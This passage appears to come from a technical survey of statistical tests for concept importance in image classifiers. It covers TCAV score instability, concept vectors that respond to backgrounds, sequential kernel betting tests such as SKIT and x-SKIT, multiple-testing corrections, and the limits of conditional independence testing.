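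The TCAV score does not always become stable along with the vector. Some pictures have a derivative close to zero, and even a tiny change in the vector can reverse its sign. If 20 of 100 zebra pictures are on this borderline and switch together, the score jumps by 0.20. For one layer of ResNet-50, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted the variance of the score as

0.0396/N + 0.00134.

Using 300 random pictures instead of 10 therefore reduces the standard deviation only from about 0.073 to 0.038, and adding more would never bring it below 0.037.

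Their remedy is to split the pictures into several sets, fit a vector to each and average the scores. By the same formula, the standard deviation is 0.038 for one run with 300 pictures and about 0.016 for the average of ten independent runs with 30 pictures each. For users who need a stable vector rather than a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using all the pictures at once and taking the difference between the mean embeddings of the two groups. This is also much faster than fitting a classifier.

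Repeating the runs with new random pictures does not reveal how much the result depends on the concept pictures, which stay the same. For the difference of means, the covariance of the vector is

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂,

where n₁ and Σ₁ are the number and covariance of the random embeddings, and n₂ and Σ₂ those of the concept embeddings. As n₁ grows, the first term disappears but the second remains. All 500 runs could agree and still reflect a peculiarity of the same 50 pictures of stripes.

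### Replacing the count with a smooth score

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the instability to the count, which records a derivative of 0.001 as 1 and one of −0.001 as 0. If the true derivative for an image is zero, the image is equally likely to count as 1 or 0, and its contribution has a variance of 0.25 however many images the tester uses to fit the vector.

They replace each 1 or 0 with

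Φ(κ·S(x)/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, τ is the standard deviation of S(x) that results from fitting the vector to a limited sample, and κ controls how sharply the score changes around zero. With κ = 1, a derivative of 0.2τ counts as 0.58, one of −0.2τ as 0.42, and one of 3τ as 0.999.

Setting κ = 1 gives the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior information. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score is the same as for the average of s separate runs that share the same pictures. The table shows the variance for a single image when the true derivative is zero.

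| Score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Count, one vector | 0.250 |
| Count, average of five vectors | 0.050 |
| Smooth score, κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| Smooth score, κ = 0.5 (matches five vectors) | 0.032 |

The smooth score has about a third less variance than the average of five vectors, but these variances do not shrink as the sample grows. More pictures bring S(x) closer to zero and reduce τ at the same rate, so their ratio varies as much as before. Without this rescaling, a smooth score would settle at 0.5 but lose the probability interpretation.

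Schnoor and colleagues recommend fitting one vector to all the available pictures, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau recommend fitting several to get a stable score. Their advice differs because it concerns different scores. Averaging over runs helps if the tester counts signs, while the smooth score has a similar effect with one vector if the tester can estimate τ well.

In an experiment with ten attributes and ten classes of birds, the smooth score with the matching κ had the lowest variance, and the ranking of the attributes hardly changed. But some attributes are more common in certain species, so their vectors partly represented species. Schnoor and colleagues computed a second set of reference vectors that gave each species equal weight. As they used more pictures, the error of some smooth scores relative to this reference rose slightly. The random error shrank, which made the difference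 between the original and equally weighted directions more visible.

### Vectors that respond to the background

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that testers can be misled by a common way of judging a concept vector, which is to measure how accurately it separates new pictures with the concept from pictures without it. For each of 148 objects, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to ResNet-50 embeddings and collected pictures that it wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse that it classified as containing one. They then fitted a second classifier with these mistakes as its positive examples. The second classifier detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original, although none of its positive examples contained the object.

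The two vectors were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal), compared with 0.44 for the "sink" and "toilet" vectors. Maps of the image regions that contributed to each detection showed that "car" vectors responded to the road as well as to wheels. "Building" vectors often responded to the upper corners of the picture, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. If a classifier used sky to recognise churches, the "building" vector could have a high TCAV score for that reason alone.

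Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured reliance on backgrounds by replacing the background of each test picture with a random one. They compared the usual vectors with vectors fitted to masks of the object, and with versions that give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the picture. The last column shows the share of positive evidence for the concept that came from inside the object's outline.

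| Vector | Accuracy, normal pictures | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.54 | 14.3% |
| Fitted to masks | 0.63 | 0.59 | 23.1% |
| Linear classifier, same weights everywhere | 0.85 | 0.57 | 18.6% |
| Fitted to masks, same weights everywhere | 0.73 | 0.61 | 22.5% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so even the best remedy leaves most of the problem unsolved. Part of the loss may come from the pasted pictures looking unnatural, but the differences between the methods are still informative. The difference of means, which Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for stability, did worst with new backgrounds, so a very stable vector can still represent the wrong thing.

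Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried removing from the original vector the part it shares with the vector fitted to the mistakes. For "car", this made roads and vegetation much less prominent in images generated to match the vector, but they did not measure how well the removal works across concepts.

The vectors contain some information about their concepts. Moving embeddings along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and the scores of most other classes about 50% of the time.

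### Practical choices

The concept has to be detectable in the chosen layer. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while objects became easier to separate in later layers. But separating a concept accurately does not guarantee that a layer is suitable. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers in which the "dog" vector did not favour dog breeds. If the layer is close to the output, the part of the network after it is nearly linear, which pushes the scores of all vectors towards 0 or 1.

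Different layers can give contradictory results. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In a network trained on ImageNet, the results from at least a quarter of the layers conflicted with those from the rest for 14% of class-concept pairs. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and Pfau and colleagues use five at regular intervals. The tester should choose the layers before seeing the scores and report the scores for all of them.

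Kim and colleagues typically use 500 random sets, and Nicolson and colleagues used 30 in a study of skin lesions. More sets make the mean score more precise, but they also make trivial differences significant in a t-test. The tester should therefore report the mean and spread of the scores for the concept vectors and the random vectors, and should also draw different subsets of the concept pictures.

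The vector represents whatever distinguishes the two groups, so the random pictures matter as much as the concept pictures. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the random pictures are often chosen rather arbitrarily and that earlier work largely overlooked the effect of this choice. If the concept pictures show hulls on water, the random pictures should show water without hulls. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking both groups from the same class to isolate a suspected shortcut, since otherwise the vector will also contain features of the class.

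In the study of skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for medical features separated pictures with the feature from random pictures with an accuracy of only 50–65%. The accuracy was 60–75% when they replaced the random pictures with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. Changing the comparison pictures can also change what the vector represents. For example, Kim and colleagues suggest the option of fitting a vector to stripes against dots and meshes, which represents stripes as opposed to other patterns. If the stripes appear only on the left of the pictures, the vector may represent "stripes on the left".

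**Correction for many concepts.** Kim and colleagues divide the significance threshold by two, which is not enough for a large study. Ten concepts, five classes and four layers make 200 tests. If none of the concepts mattered, a threshold of 0.025 would still produce five false findings on average. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025. Reaching it with shuffled labels takes at least 3,999 shuffles per test if the real vector counts as one of the draws, as in the conditional randomization test. Pfau and colleagues leave the real vector out of the count, so their formula can give a p-value of exactly zero, which is too low.

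Controlling the false discovery rate is less demanding when many concepts matter. At a target rate of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg p-value cutoff for 20 findings is 0.01. But tests in different layers are dependent because they use the same pictures, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is safer. It lowers the cutoff to about 0.0017, which takes nearly 600 shuffles per test to reach.

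## Resampling concept scores and embeddings

Unlike a concept activation vector, a test can hold other concepts fixed by resampling, as in the conditional randomization test. Teneggi and Sulam make this practical for images by using scores for about 20 concepts chosen by the user instead of pixels. With so few scores for each of thousands of images, simple methods can estimate how the score for one concept, such as water, varies among images with similar scores for the other 19. The user can also change the list of concepts without needing a new generative model.

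These tests need no gradients, and they leave the images and the classifier unchanged. They measure evidence by betting instead of with p-values.

### Testing by betting

A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in rounds. In round t, the bettor stakes a fraction v_t of the current wealth, looks at new data and receives a payoff k_t between −1 and 1 for each unit staked. The new wealth is

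K_t = K_{t−1} · (1 + v_t · k_t).

The test rejects the null hypothesis once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If v = 0.5 and k = 0.4 in every round, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 each time. It is 18.5 after round 16 and passes 20 in round 17.

The game has to be fair, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, the average payoff is zero given everything the bettor has seen so far. Suppose 1,000 bettors each start with 1 and play a fair game, stopping if they reach 20. On average, their total wealth at the end is no more than the 1,000 they started with. Nobody can fall below zero, so on average at most 50 of them, or 5%, can reach 20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers all rounds at once, so the tester can check the wealth after every round and stop at any time. Checking an ordinary p-value after every round and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05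 would push the Type I error well above 5%.

To get a fair game, Teneggi and Sulam compare a real record D with an artificial record D̃ that would have the same distribution if the null hypothesis were true. The payoff is

k_t = tanh(ρ_t(D) − ρ_t(D̃)),

where ρ_t is a function that should give higher values to real records than to artificial ones. If the null hypothesis is true, exchanging D and D̃ makes no difference, so a gap of 0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3. The function tanh keeps the payoff between −1 and 1 and preserves this symmetry, so the average payoff is zero.

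The bettor learns ρ_t from earlier rounds with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. The RBF kernel, for example, is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the records and σ is a width that the tester sets. ρ_t is a record's average similarity to earlier real records minus its average similarity to artificial ones. A bad choice of ρ_t reduces the test's power but does not make the game unfair. The same is true of the stake, provided the bettor chooses it before seeing the round's data. A constant stake can drive the wealth towards zero even when the null hypothesis is false, so Teneggi and Sulam start the stake at zero, raise it after gains and lower it after losses.

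Strong dependence tends to produce large payoffs and early rejection, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by rejection time. P-values often cannot rank the top concepts, because several may tie at the smallest value possible with the number of draws. Betting also takes less computation, because it goes through the dataset at most once, whereas the conditional randomization test resamples the whole dataset perhaps 100 times.

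The ranking is less well supported than the rejections. Teneggi and Sulam observe that rejection times reflect the strength of dependence in their experiments, but they describe guarantees for this as an open question. Rejection time also does not measure how far a concept moves the score. They set the kernel width σ from the typical distance between observed values, so if a classifier's scores ranged from 0.9000 to 0.9003 instead of from 0.1 to 0.9, the width would shrink in proportion and the rejection times would stay the same.

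### SKIT, c-SKIT and x-SKIT

The three tests correspond to Teneggi and Sulam's three null hypotheses. Sequential kernelized independence testing (SKIT) is an existing method, and they developed the other two tests from it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What each round draws or swaps | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIT | Ŷ ⫫ Z_j | takes two images and swaps their scores for concept j | the real pairs of classifier score and concept score with the swapped pairs |
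| c-SKIT | Ŷ ⫫ Z_j given Z_−j | takes one image and draws a new score for concept j that fits the image's other concept scores | the real row of scores with the row containing the new score |
| x-SKIT | Ŷ(S ∪ {j}) =ᵈ Ŷ(S) | draws one embedding that has the image's scores for S and j, and another that has its scores for S only | the classifier's scores for the two embeddings |

The boat example shows how the bets work. Half of the photographs contain water, and a hull appears in 80% of those with water and 20% of the rest. The classifier outputs 0.9 for photographs with water and 0.1 for those without. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the kernel counts two values as similar only if they are equal, the bettor knows the true frequencies, and the stake is always half.

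**SKIT.** For a pair of values, ρ is the share of photographs with that combination minus the share expected under independence. It is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for (0.9, water) and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for (0.9, no water). If only one of the two photographs has water, ρ is 0.25 for each real pair and −0.25 for each swapped pair, so the payoff is tanh(1) = 0.76. If both photographs have water or neither does, swapping changes nothing and the payoff is zero. The bettor needs ten wins for the wealth to pass 20, which takes 20 rounds on average. The same calculation for the hull gives about 44 rounds. SKIT therefore ranks water first, but it also rejects the null hypothesis for the hull, which the classifier ignores.

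When c-SKIT tests the hull given water, real and artificial rows have the same distribution, because the hull adds no information about the score once water is known. The bettor's wealth therefore has no tendency to grow. When c-SKIT tests water given the hull, the new value differs from the old one in only 32% of rounds, because a photograph with a hull usually has water. The payoff in those rounds is tanh(0.16) = 0.16, so the bettor needs 40 wins, which take 125 rounds on average. The test is slow even though the score depends entirely on water.

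**x-SKIT.** In this example, the tester tests water in the photograph with water and a hull, and S contains only the hull. The first embedding always gives a score of 0.9, and the second does so 80% of the time. The payoff is tanh(0.4) = 0.38 when the two scores differ, and rejection takes 90 rounds on average. The rounds use new draws, not new test photographs, so the tester can run as many as they want.

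### Drawing the substitutes

SKIT gets its artificial records by swapping, but c-SKIT and x-SKIT each need a sampler. For continuous scores, Teneggi and Sulam use kernel density estimation, which builds a distribution by placing a small bell curve on each observed value. To draw a new water score for an image, c-SKIT takes four steps:

1. Compare the image's other 19 scores with those of every training image.
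2. Give each training image a weight that is larger the closer its scores are.
3. Pick one training image at random, in proportion to the weights.
4. Take that image's water score and add a small amount of random noise.

For x-SKIT, the same method draws scores for all the concepts that are not fixed. The sampler then returns the embedding of the training image whose scores, across all concepts, are nearest to the fixed and drawn scores. Every embedding comes from a real image, so the classifier never scores an unnatural one, but the image may match the fixed scores only roughly. With binary scores, such as whether a bird has an orange bill, the sampler needs no density estimate and picks at random among the images that match on the fixed concepts.

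The width of the weights determines how strictly the sampler holds the other concepts fixed. With weights w_i, the effective number of training images behind a draw is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

If the weights are nearly equal, the draw almost ignores the other concepts. Teneggi and Sulam set n_eff to 2,000 for their photographs, which is rather loose. One of their datasets, Imagenette, has 9,469 training images in ten classes, or about 950 per class, so some of the substitutes for a picture of a church must come from other classes. If those substitutes fit the picture's other scores badly, the bettor can win by detecting the mismatch, and c-SKIT may reject a true null hypothesis.

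*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. One experiment tested whether a full image reveals more about an object's shape than a cropped version does. When the crop already contained the whole object, the null hypothesis was true, yet three earlier betting tests soon rejected it in nearly every run. On car insurance data with a true null hypothesis, two of the three again had false rejection rates near 1. The third, e-CRT, controlled its error rate better but often missed real dependence. The paper did not test c-SKIT, which has the same weakness in principle because its guarantee assumes the exact conditional distribution and its sampler only estimates it.

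Extra rounds make the problem worse. Suppose errors in the sampler limit the bettor's average unfair gain to 0.1% of the current wealth per round. By He and Sutherland's reasoning, the Type I error over 800 rounds is then at most

0.05 · exp(800 × 0.001) ≈ 0.11.

With a gain of 0.5%, the bound exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee. A tester who continues until the test rejects may therefore be detecting the sampler's errors.

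He and Sutherland avoid drawing substitutes. In the boat example, their test predicts both the boat score and the water score from the other concepts, then checks whether the prediction errors are still related. The main bias is proportional to the product of the two prediction models' errors, so it is small if either model is accurate. Their test controlled its error rate much better than the earlier ones, although it has no exact guarantee when the predictions are estimates.

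*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* also uses regression instead of sampling, and applies it to units inside a network. Its test measures correlation between the prediction errors, so it can miss a dependence in which very high and very low values of a unit both raise the outcome.

### Twenty concepts at once

Testing 20 concepts with a threshold of 20 for each would not control the false discovery rate. Teneggi and Sulam therefore run all the tests side by side and raise the thresholds. With m concepts, finding number s needs a wealth of

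m / (α · s).

For 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the wealth must reach 20/0.05 = 400 for the first finding, 200 for the second and 133 for the third. The threshold falls to 20, the value for a single test, only at the twentieth finding. If the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, it takes 33 rounds to reach 400 and 30 to reach 200, compared with 17 for a single test.

The tests for different concepts are dependent because they use the same images. The guarantee holds for any kind of dependence, unlike the guarantee of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

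The rule is stricter than it has to be. The theorem behind it allows a list of R findings if each has a wealth of at least m/(αR). With m = 20 and α = 0.05, the threshold for ten findings is 20/(0.05 × 10) = 40, so ten concepts that each reached 50 would all qualify. But Teneggi and Sulam's procedure requires the first finding to reach 400, so it would report none.

For longer lists, *Localizing predictive concepts* groups correlated units into a tree and tests large groups first. It tests a smaller group only after rejecting the null hypothesis for the group that contains it. In a layer of 200 units, the p-value threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a group of 50 and 0.00025 for a single unit. This procedure limits the chance of even one false finding in the tree to 5%, which is stricter than controlling the false discovery rate.

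### Tests on synthetic data

Teneggi and Sulam first tried the tests on three artificial concept scores with a known effect on the outcome:

Y = sigmoid(β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂Z₃ + β₃Z₃) + noise.

Z₁ and Z₂ are independent normal variables, and Z₃ is Z₁ plus normal noise. The null hypothesis for SKIT holds when β₂ = 0, because the outcome is then independent of Z₂. The null hypothesis for c-SKIT holds when β₁ = 0, because Z₁ then adds no information about the outcome once Z₂ and Z₃ are known. The null hypothesis for x-SKIT holds in a case where Z₃ = 0, because Z₂ is multiplied by Z₃ and so doesn't affect the outcome. The researchers repeated each test 100 times with up to 1,000 samples. With the RBF kernel, all three tests controlled the Type I error, and they rejected false null hypotheses sooner when the effect was larger.

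Teneggi and Sulam also tried a linear kernel, which measures similarity by multiplying values. With this kernel, c-SKIT never found the dependence, however strong it was. They explain that the kernel has to be characteristic, meaning that it can distinguish any two different distributions. The RBF kernel has this property for ordinary numerical data, but the linear kernel does not, and collecting more data would not help. They list this requirement as a limitation because the usual kernels may not be characteristic for discrete data or graphs. A failure to reject can therefore result from the choice of kernel.

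In the next experiment, Teneggi and Sulam trained a ResNet18 on 50,000 pictures of coloured handwritten digits in a 4 × 4 grid to count each kind of digit. The network was more than 99% accurate on new pictures. They then tested which other counts mattered for the predicted number of red threes. They had generated the pictures so that the actual number of red threes depended on the product of the numbers of orange threes and green fives. The number of green fives depended on the number of blue zeros, while blue twos and purple sevens were independent of the red threes.

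| Test | Digit that should not matter | Result with the RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SKIT | blue twos and purple sevens | error under control, both ranked last |
| c-SKIT | blue zeros, given the other digits | error under control |
| x-SKIT | green fives, in a picture without orange threes | error under control |

When a picture contained orange threes, x-SKIT correctly found that green fives mattered. With only 100 samples, c-SKIT wrongly ranked blue twos above green fives, so a small dataset can produce a misleading ranking.

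In both experiments, the researchers knew the conditional distributions and sampled from them exactly. The results therefore support the betting procedure but do not test the density estimates used for photographs.

In the digit experiment, green fives are "important" only in the sense that their number is associated with the prediction. The other digits predict the number of red threes with at most 90% accuracy, so a network that is over 99% accurate must be using the red threes themselves. Teneggi and Sulam compare x-SKIT with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, which highlighted only the red threes. They regard this as a shortcoming of heatmaps, but Grad-CAM is probably right about what the network uses to count red threes, because removing a green five from the picture should hardly change an accurate count.

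### Animals, birds and everyday objects

Teneggi and Sulam tested eight vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP, on photographs. They classified each image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a text such as "A photo of a zebra". They repeated each test 100 times on new samples and recorded how often and how soon it rejected the null hypothesis.

The comparison method was a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which replaces the original classifier with a linear model that takes only the concept scores as inputs. A concept's importance is the size of its weight in the linear model. These weights describe the replacement model, which was also less accurate than the original, at 95.1% against 99.5% on animals and 95.9% against 99.0% on everyday objects.

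The table shows rank agreement and F1 scores. Rank agreement compares the rankings from different vision-language models, and ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The F1 score compares the concepts found important with those annotators marked as present, and is 1 if the two lists match.

| Dataset | Method | Rank agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | SKIT | 0.50 | 0.65 |
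| | c-SKIT | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| | Bottleneck model | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| CUB (birds) | x-SKIT, one concept fixed | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| | x-SKIT, two fixed | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| | x-SKIT, four fixed | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Imagenette (everyday objects) | SKIT | 0.51 | – |
| | c-SKIT | 0.54 | – |
| | x-SKIT, one concept fixed | 0.59 | – |
| | x-SKIT, two fixed | 0.56 | – |
| | x-SKIT, four fixed | 0.53 | – |
| | Bottleneck model | 0.45 | – |

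**AwA2** contains 37,322 images of 50 animal species, with 85 attributes annotated for each species as a whole. The researchers used the ten species that the models classified best. For each, they tested the ten most frequent attributes and ten absent ones, with at most 400 rounds for SKIT and 800 for c-SKIT. Because they counted the ten highest-ranked attributes as important, the F1 score is the share of those ten that the species has. Picking ten of the twenty at random would give 0.50 on average, so c-SKIT's 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing.

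That does not make c-SKIT a poor test, because the F1 score measures whether an attribute is present, while c-SKIT tests whether it is linked to the prediction. A zebra has hooves, but a classifier may recognise it by its stripes alone. A conditional test that correctly dismisses hooves gets a lower F1 score than a test that accepts everything typical of zebras. The published attributes for dalmatians also seem to be wrong. They are identical to those for elephants, including tusks and tough skin, so either the table contains a copying error or the researchers tested one of the ten classes with the wrong attributes.

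**CUB** contains 11,788 images of 200 bird species. Annotators recorded 312 attributes for each image, such as bill shape, and how certain they were of each. Teneggi and Sulam applied x-SKIT to 100 images from ten species, with up to 200 rounds per test. They used the human annotations as concept scores to evaluate the test separately from the models' ability to recognise attributes. For each image, they chose seven attributes that were present and seven that were absent. In this experiment, they counted an attribute as important if the tests rejected its null hypothesis more than 5% of the time.

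The design of the experiment largely explains the high F1 score of 0.93. For the seven present attributes, the researchers chose those most over-represented in the image's species compared with the whole dataset. Suppose a species has 60 images, and an attribute appears in 54 of them and in 589 images overall. The species makes up 0.5% of all images but 9% (54/589) of images with the attribute. Fixing the attribute therefore makes the species 18 times as likely, which raises the distribution of scores for any classifier that recognises the species, whether or not it uses that attribute.

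Absent attributes have the opposite advantage. If 589 images show an attribute that the species never has, fixing its absence raises the species' share only from 0.51% to 0.54%, and a test with 200 rounds is unlikely to detect that change. A classifier that recognised birds by their heads alone could therefore get a high F1 score for wing colour.

Rank agreement was high on CUB for a similar reason. All eight models used the same annotations, so the sampler drew from the same matching images each time, and the models classified most of those images correctly. Agreement was much lower on Imagenette, where each model computed its own concept scores from text.

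**Imagenette** has 13,394 images in ten easily distinguished classes, such as churches, parachutes and chainsaws, but no annotated attributes. Teneggi and Sulam used SpLiCe, a method that describes an image's embedding with a few words, to select 20 concepts for the whole dataset. For x-SKIT, they used the top ten words for each image and the four concepts that the bottleneck model ranked lowest. The models agreed on whether a concept was important in 67–71% of cases. The text of the published version gives 0.71 as the rank agreement, but that figure is the agreement on importance, and the highest rank agreement was 0.59.

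Agreement between different models' rankings does not show that the rankings are correct. Two models may rely on different concepts, and accurate rankings should then differ. The rankings may also agree only because the models classify the same images in the same way. Teneggi and Sulam planned user studies to compare the rankings with human intuition, but these would not show which concepts a classifier uses either.

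### An application to cancer slides

Pathology also needs concept tests, because models that predict a patient's survival from microscope slides usually provide only a heatmap. *SAGE* (Lamane, Diab and colleagues, 2026) explains such models with scores for 25 concepts, such as necrosis (dead tissue) and lymphocytes (a type of immune cell). A vision-language model trained on pathology images scores every patch of a slide, and *SAGE* averages these scores, giving more weight to patches that receive more attention in the survival model. It then correlates each concept's score with the predicted survival across patients and obtains p-values by shuffling. Like SKIT, this tests the null hypothesis without holding other concepts fixed.

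In one type of kidney cancer, the score for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, had a correlation of 0.83 with predicted survival. That fits earlier findings that patients whose tumours form many blood vessels tend to do better. Across seven cancers, necrosis had the strongest average association with predictions of poor survival. Lamane and colleagues tested 175 pairs of concept and cancer and marked those with p < 0.05. If none of the associations were real, about nine pairs would still meet that threshold by chance. They describe the associations as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of causes.

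A concept's name needs checking against the images that score highly for it. In one result, "hypercellularity", an unusually high density of cells, was associated with longer predicted survival, although it can be a sign of a fast-growing tumour. The researchers found dense groups of immune cells in the high-scoring patches, which could explain the favourable prediction. Teneggi and Sulam also warn that a network may not represent a user's concepts well, and that the chosen concepts may not be the most informative ones for the task. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* addresses an earlier step with a hypothesis test for whether the embeddings have structure that could be divided into concepts.

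Lamane and colleagues also checked their list of 25 concepts by training a second survival model whose only inputs were the similarities between patches and descriptions of the concepts. On average it predicted as well as the model that used the full embeddings, with a concordance of 0.625 for both. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. The equal scores suggest that the list covers much of the information needed to predict survival, though not necessarily the features that the original model uses. With another vision-language model, MUSK, the concordance for kidney cancer fell from 0.740 to 0.595, so the result also depends on how well the vision-language model connects text and images.

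### Fixing water also makes hulls more likely

Even with a perfect sampler, x-SKIT can reject the null hypothesis for a concept that the classifier ignores. In the boat example, it does so for the hull when S is empty. The same problem affects water if the classifier instead gives 0.9 to every photograph with a hull and 0.1 to every other. For a photograph with both, x-SKIT with an empty S will reject the null hypothesis for water if it runs long enough, because photographs with water are more likely to contain hulls.

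If S contains the hull, both embeddings come from photographs with hulls, so every score is 0.9 and the wealth never grows. The result for water therefore depends on whether S contains the hull. Teneggi and Sulam choose S at random and average over the sets. Suppose there are 14 concepts, as in the CUB experiment, none of the 12 concepts besides water and hull carries information about hulls, and x-SKIT always detects a difference when there is one.

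| Concepts held fixed | Share of sets that contain the hull | Rejection rate for water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 92% |
| 2 | 15% | 85% |
| 4 | 31% | 69% |
| 12 | 92% | 8% |
| 13 | 100% | 0% |

With a cutoff of 5%, water counts as important unless S contains all 13 other concepts. Averaging hides the fact that the test rejects exactly when S lacks the hull. A tester can show this by reporting the rejection rate for water separately for sets with and without each of the other concepts, but only if "hull" is on the list.

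## Separating the concept from others that occur with it

To separate the effect of a hull from that of the water around it, a tester has to choose which other concepts to hold fixed. If the tester does not hold a correlated concept such as water fixed, the test can attribute its effect to the hull. Holding each additional concept fixed reduces that risk but also reduces how much the tested concept can vary.

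### Holding too much fixed

Suppose a tester holds fur, tail and muzzle fixed while testing whether "dog" matters to a classifier. Together, these three almost always determine whether a photograph shows a dog. A sampler will therefore replace the "dog" score with nearly the same score, and the test will detect no effect, even if the classifier responds only to dogs.

*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) reports this failure in a simulation. The outcome was sin(X₁) plus noise, and X₂ was a near-copy of X₁. With X₂ held fixed, the test missed X₁ in all five runs, although no other feature influenced the outcome. A near-copy does not always hide an effect, since the test found X₁ every time when the outcome was X₁ plus noise.

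Holding the correct label fixed can also hide the features that the classifier uses to recognise the class. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras entirely by their stripes. Nearly every zebra picture has stripes and few others do, so once the label is known, stripes explain almost nothing more about the prediction. Conditioning on the label is still sensible when searching for shortcuts, because any dependence beyond the label is then suspicious.

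Since either choice can mislead, the tester can report two versions of the test. For the hull, one version could hold only weakly related concepts fixed, and the other could also hold water, sky and horizon fixed. If only the first version rejects the null hypothesis, either the added concepts account for the association or the data cannot separate them from the hull. *MANCE* (2026) recommends a similar approach for methods that erase a concept from a network's representation. To check whether erasing "male" damages other attributes of celebrity faces, it examines both the five attributes least correlated with "male" and the five most correlated, because reporting only one group can hide a method's weakness.

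### When only ten images can tell the difference

Half of 1,000 photographs contain water, and hull and water disagree in 1% of them.

| | Hull | No hull |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 495 | 5 |
| No water | 5 | 495 |

A classifier that uses only water and one that uses only hulls would give the same scores to 990 of these photographs, so distinguishing the two classifiers requires the other ten.

Ten photographs are enough if the score is always exactly 0.9 or 0.1. Real scores also vary for other reasons. If the effects of hull and water add up and the remaining variation has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the hull's estimated effect is

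σ / √(n · v · (1 − r²)),

where n is the number of photographs, v = 0.25 is the variance of a concept present in half of them, and r = 0.98 is the correlation between hull and water. With σ = 0.2, the standard error is 0.064, compared with 0.013 if the two were uncorrelated. The test would easily detect an effect of 0.8 but would probably miss one of 0.1. The 1,000 photographs are worth only about 40 in which hull and water vary independently.

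The ten photographs may also be unrepresentative. Boats without water might be in showrooms, where the lighting differs too. The disagreements might instead be labelling mistakes. A detector that is wrong about hulls in 1% of photographs would produce about ten such disagreements even if hulls and water always occurred together. The tester can check each one by eye because there are so few.

Collecting more mismatched photographs helps far more than collecting photographs at random. Adding 90 with water but no hull and 90 with a hull but no water would raise the effective number of photographs from 40 to about 640. Reaching that number by random sampling would take about 16,000 photographs. The tester can choose which combinations to add because the null hypothesis concerns the scores for a given combination of hull and water, not how common each combination is. However, the new photographs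 must be typical of their combination.

If hull and water are always either both present or both absent, no analysis of the photographs can separate them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, make the same point about concepts in language models. They add that, in theory, a couple of examples in which one concept occurs without the other are enough to separate them. In their experiments, linear probes represented concepts consistently until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.5, and became worse above that.

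Overlap can also be missing in real data. Rane and colleagues wanted to test their brain-age network on a group in which a concept, such as employment status, did not correlate with age, so they divided participants into two-year age bins and tried to balance the concept within each bin. This worked for six of the eight concepts, and removing the correlation changed the average error by at most 0.069 years, which was not significant. Balancing was impossible for employment status and scan date because some bins had nobody in one of the categories. The youngest bins, for example, had no retired participants. The check would have been most useful for these two concepts, because they were the top-ranked concepts of the two methods that the researchers were comparing.

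### The Shah and Peters result

Conditional tests would not be reliable in general even with unlimited overlap. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, for continuous variables A, B and C, no test of whether A and B are independent given C can both control its Type I error in general and have useful power, however large the sample.

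The proof hides one variable inside another. Suppose a photograph has a sky score of 0.4137 and a water score of 0.85. Writing the water score into the later decimal places of the sky score gives 0.41370000085. If every photograph's sky score contains its water score in this way, the separate water score adds no information, so the null hypothesis is true. But the data have changed only from the tenth decimal place onwards, so a test that rejected the null hypothesis before will almost certainly reject it again, this time wrongly. The full proof also adds a little noise to keep the variables continuous.

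Real sky scores are unlikely to contain hidden water scores, but the tester still has to rule out some distributions by assumption. Ordinary independence tests do not need such an assumption, because shuffling the water scores among all the photographs always gives a valid comparison.

The theorem does not apply if the concepts held fixed take only a few values. If water is marked as present or absent, the tester can shuffle the hull labels separately among photographs with and without water, then combine the results. But 20 such concepts have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so in a sample of 1,000 photographs many combinations may occur only once, leaving nothing to shuffle. Reducing a continuous water score to "present" or "absent" also lets the amount of water vary with the hull within each group.

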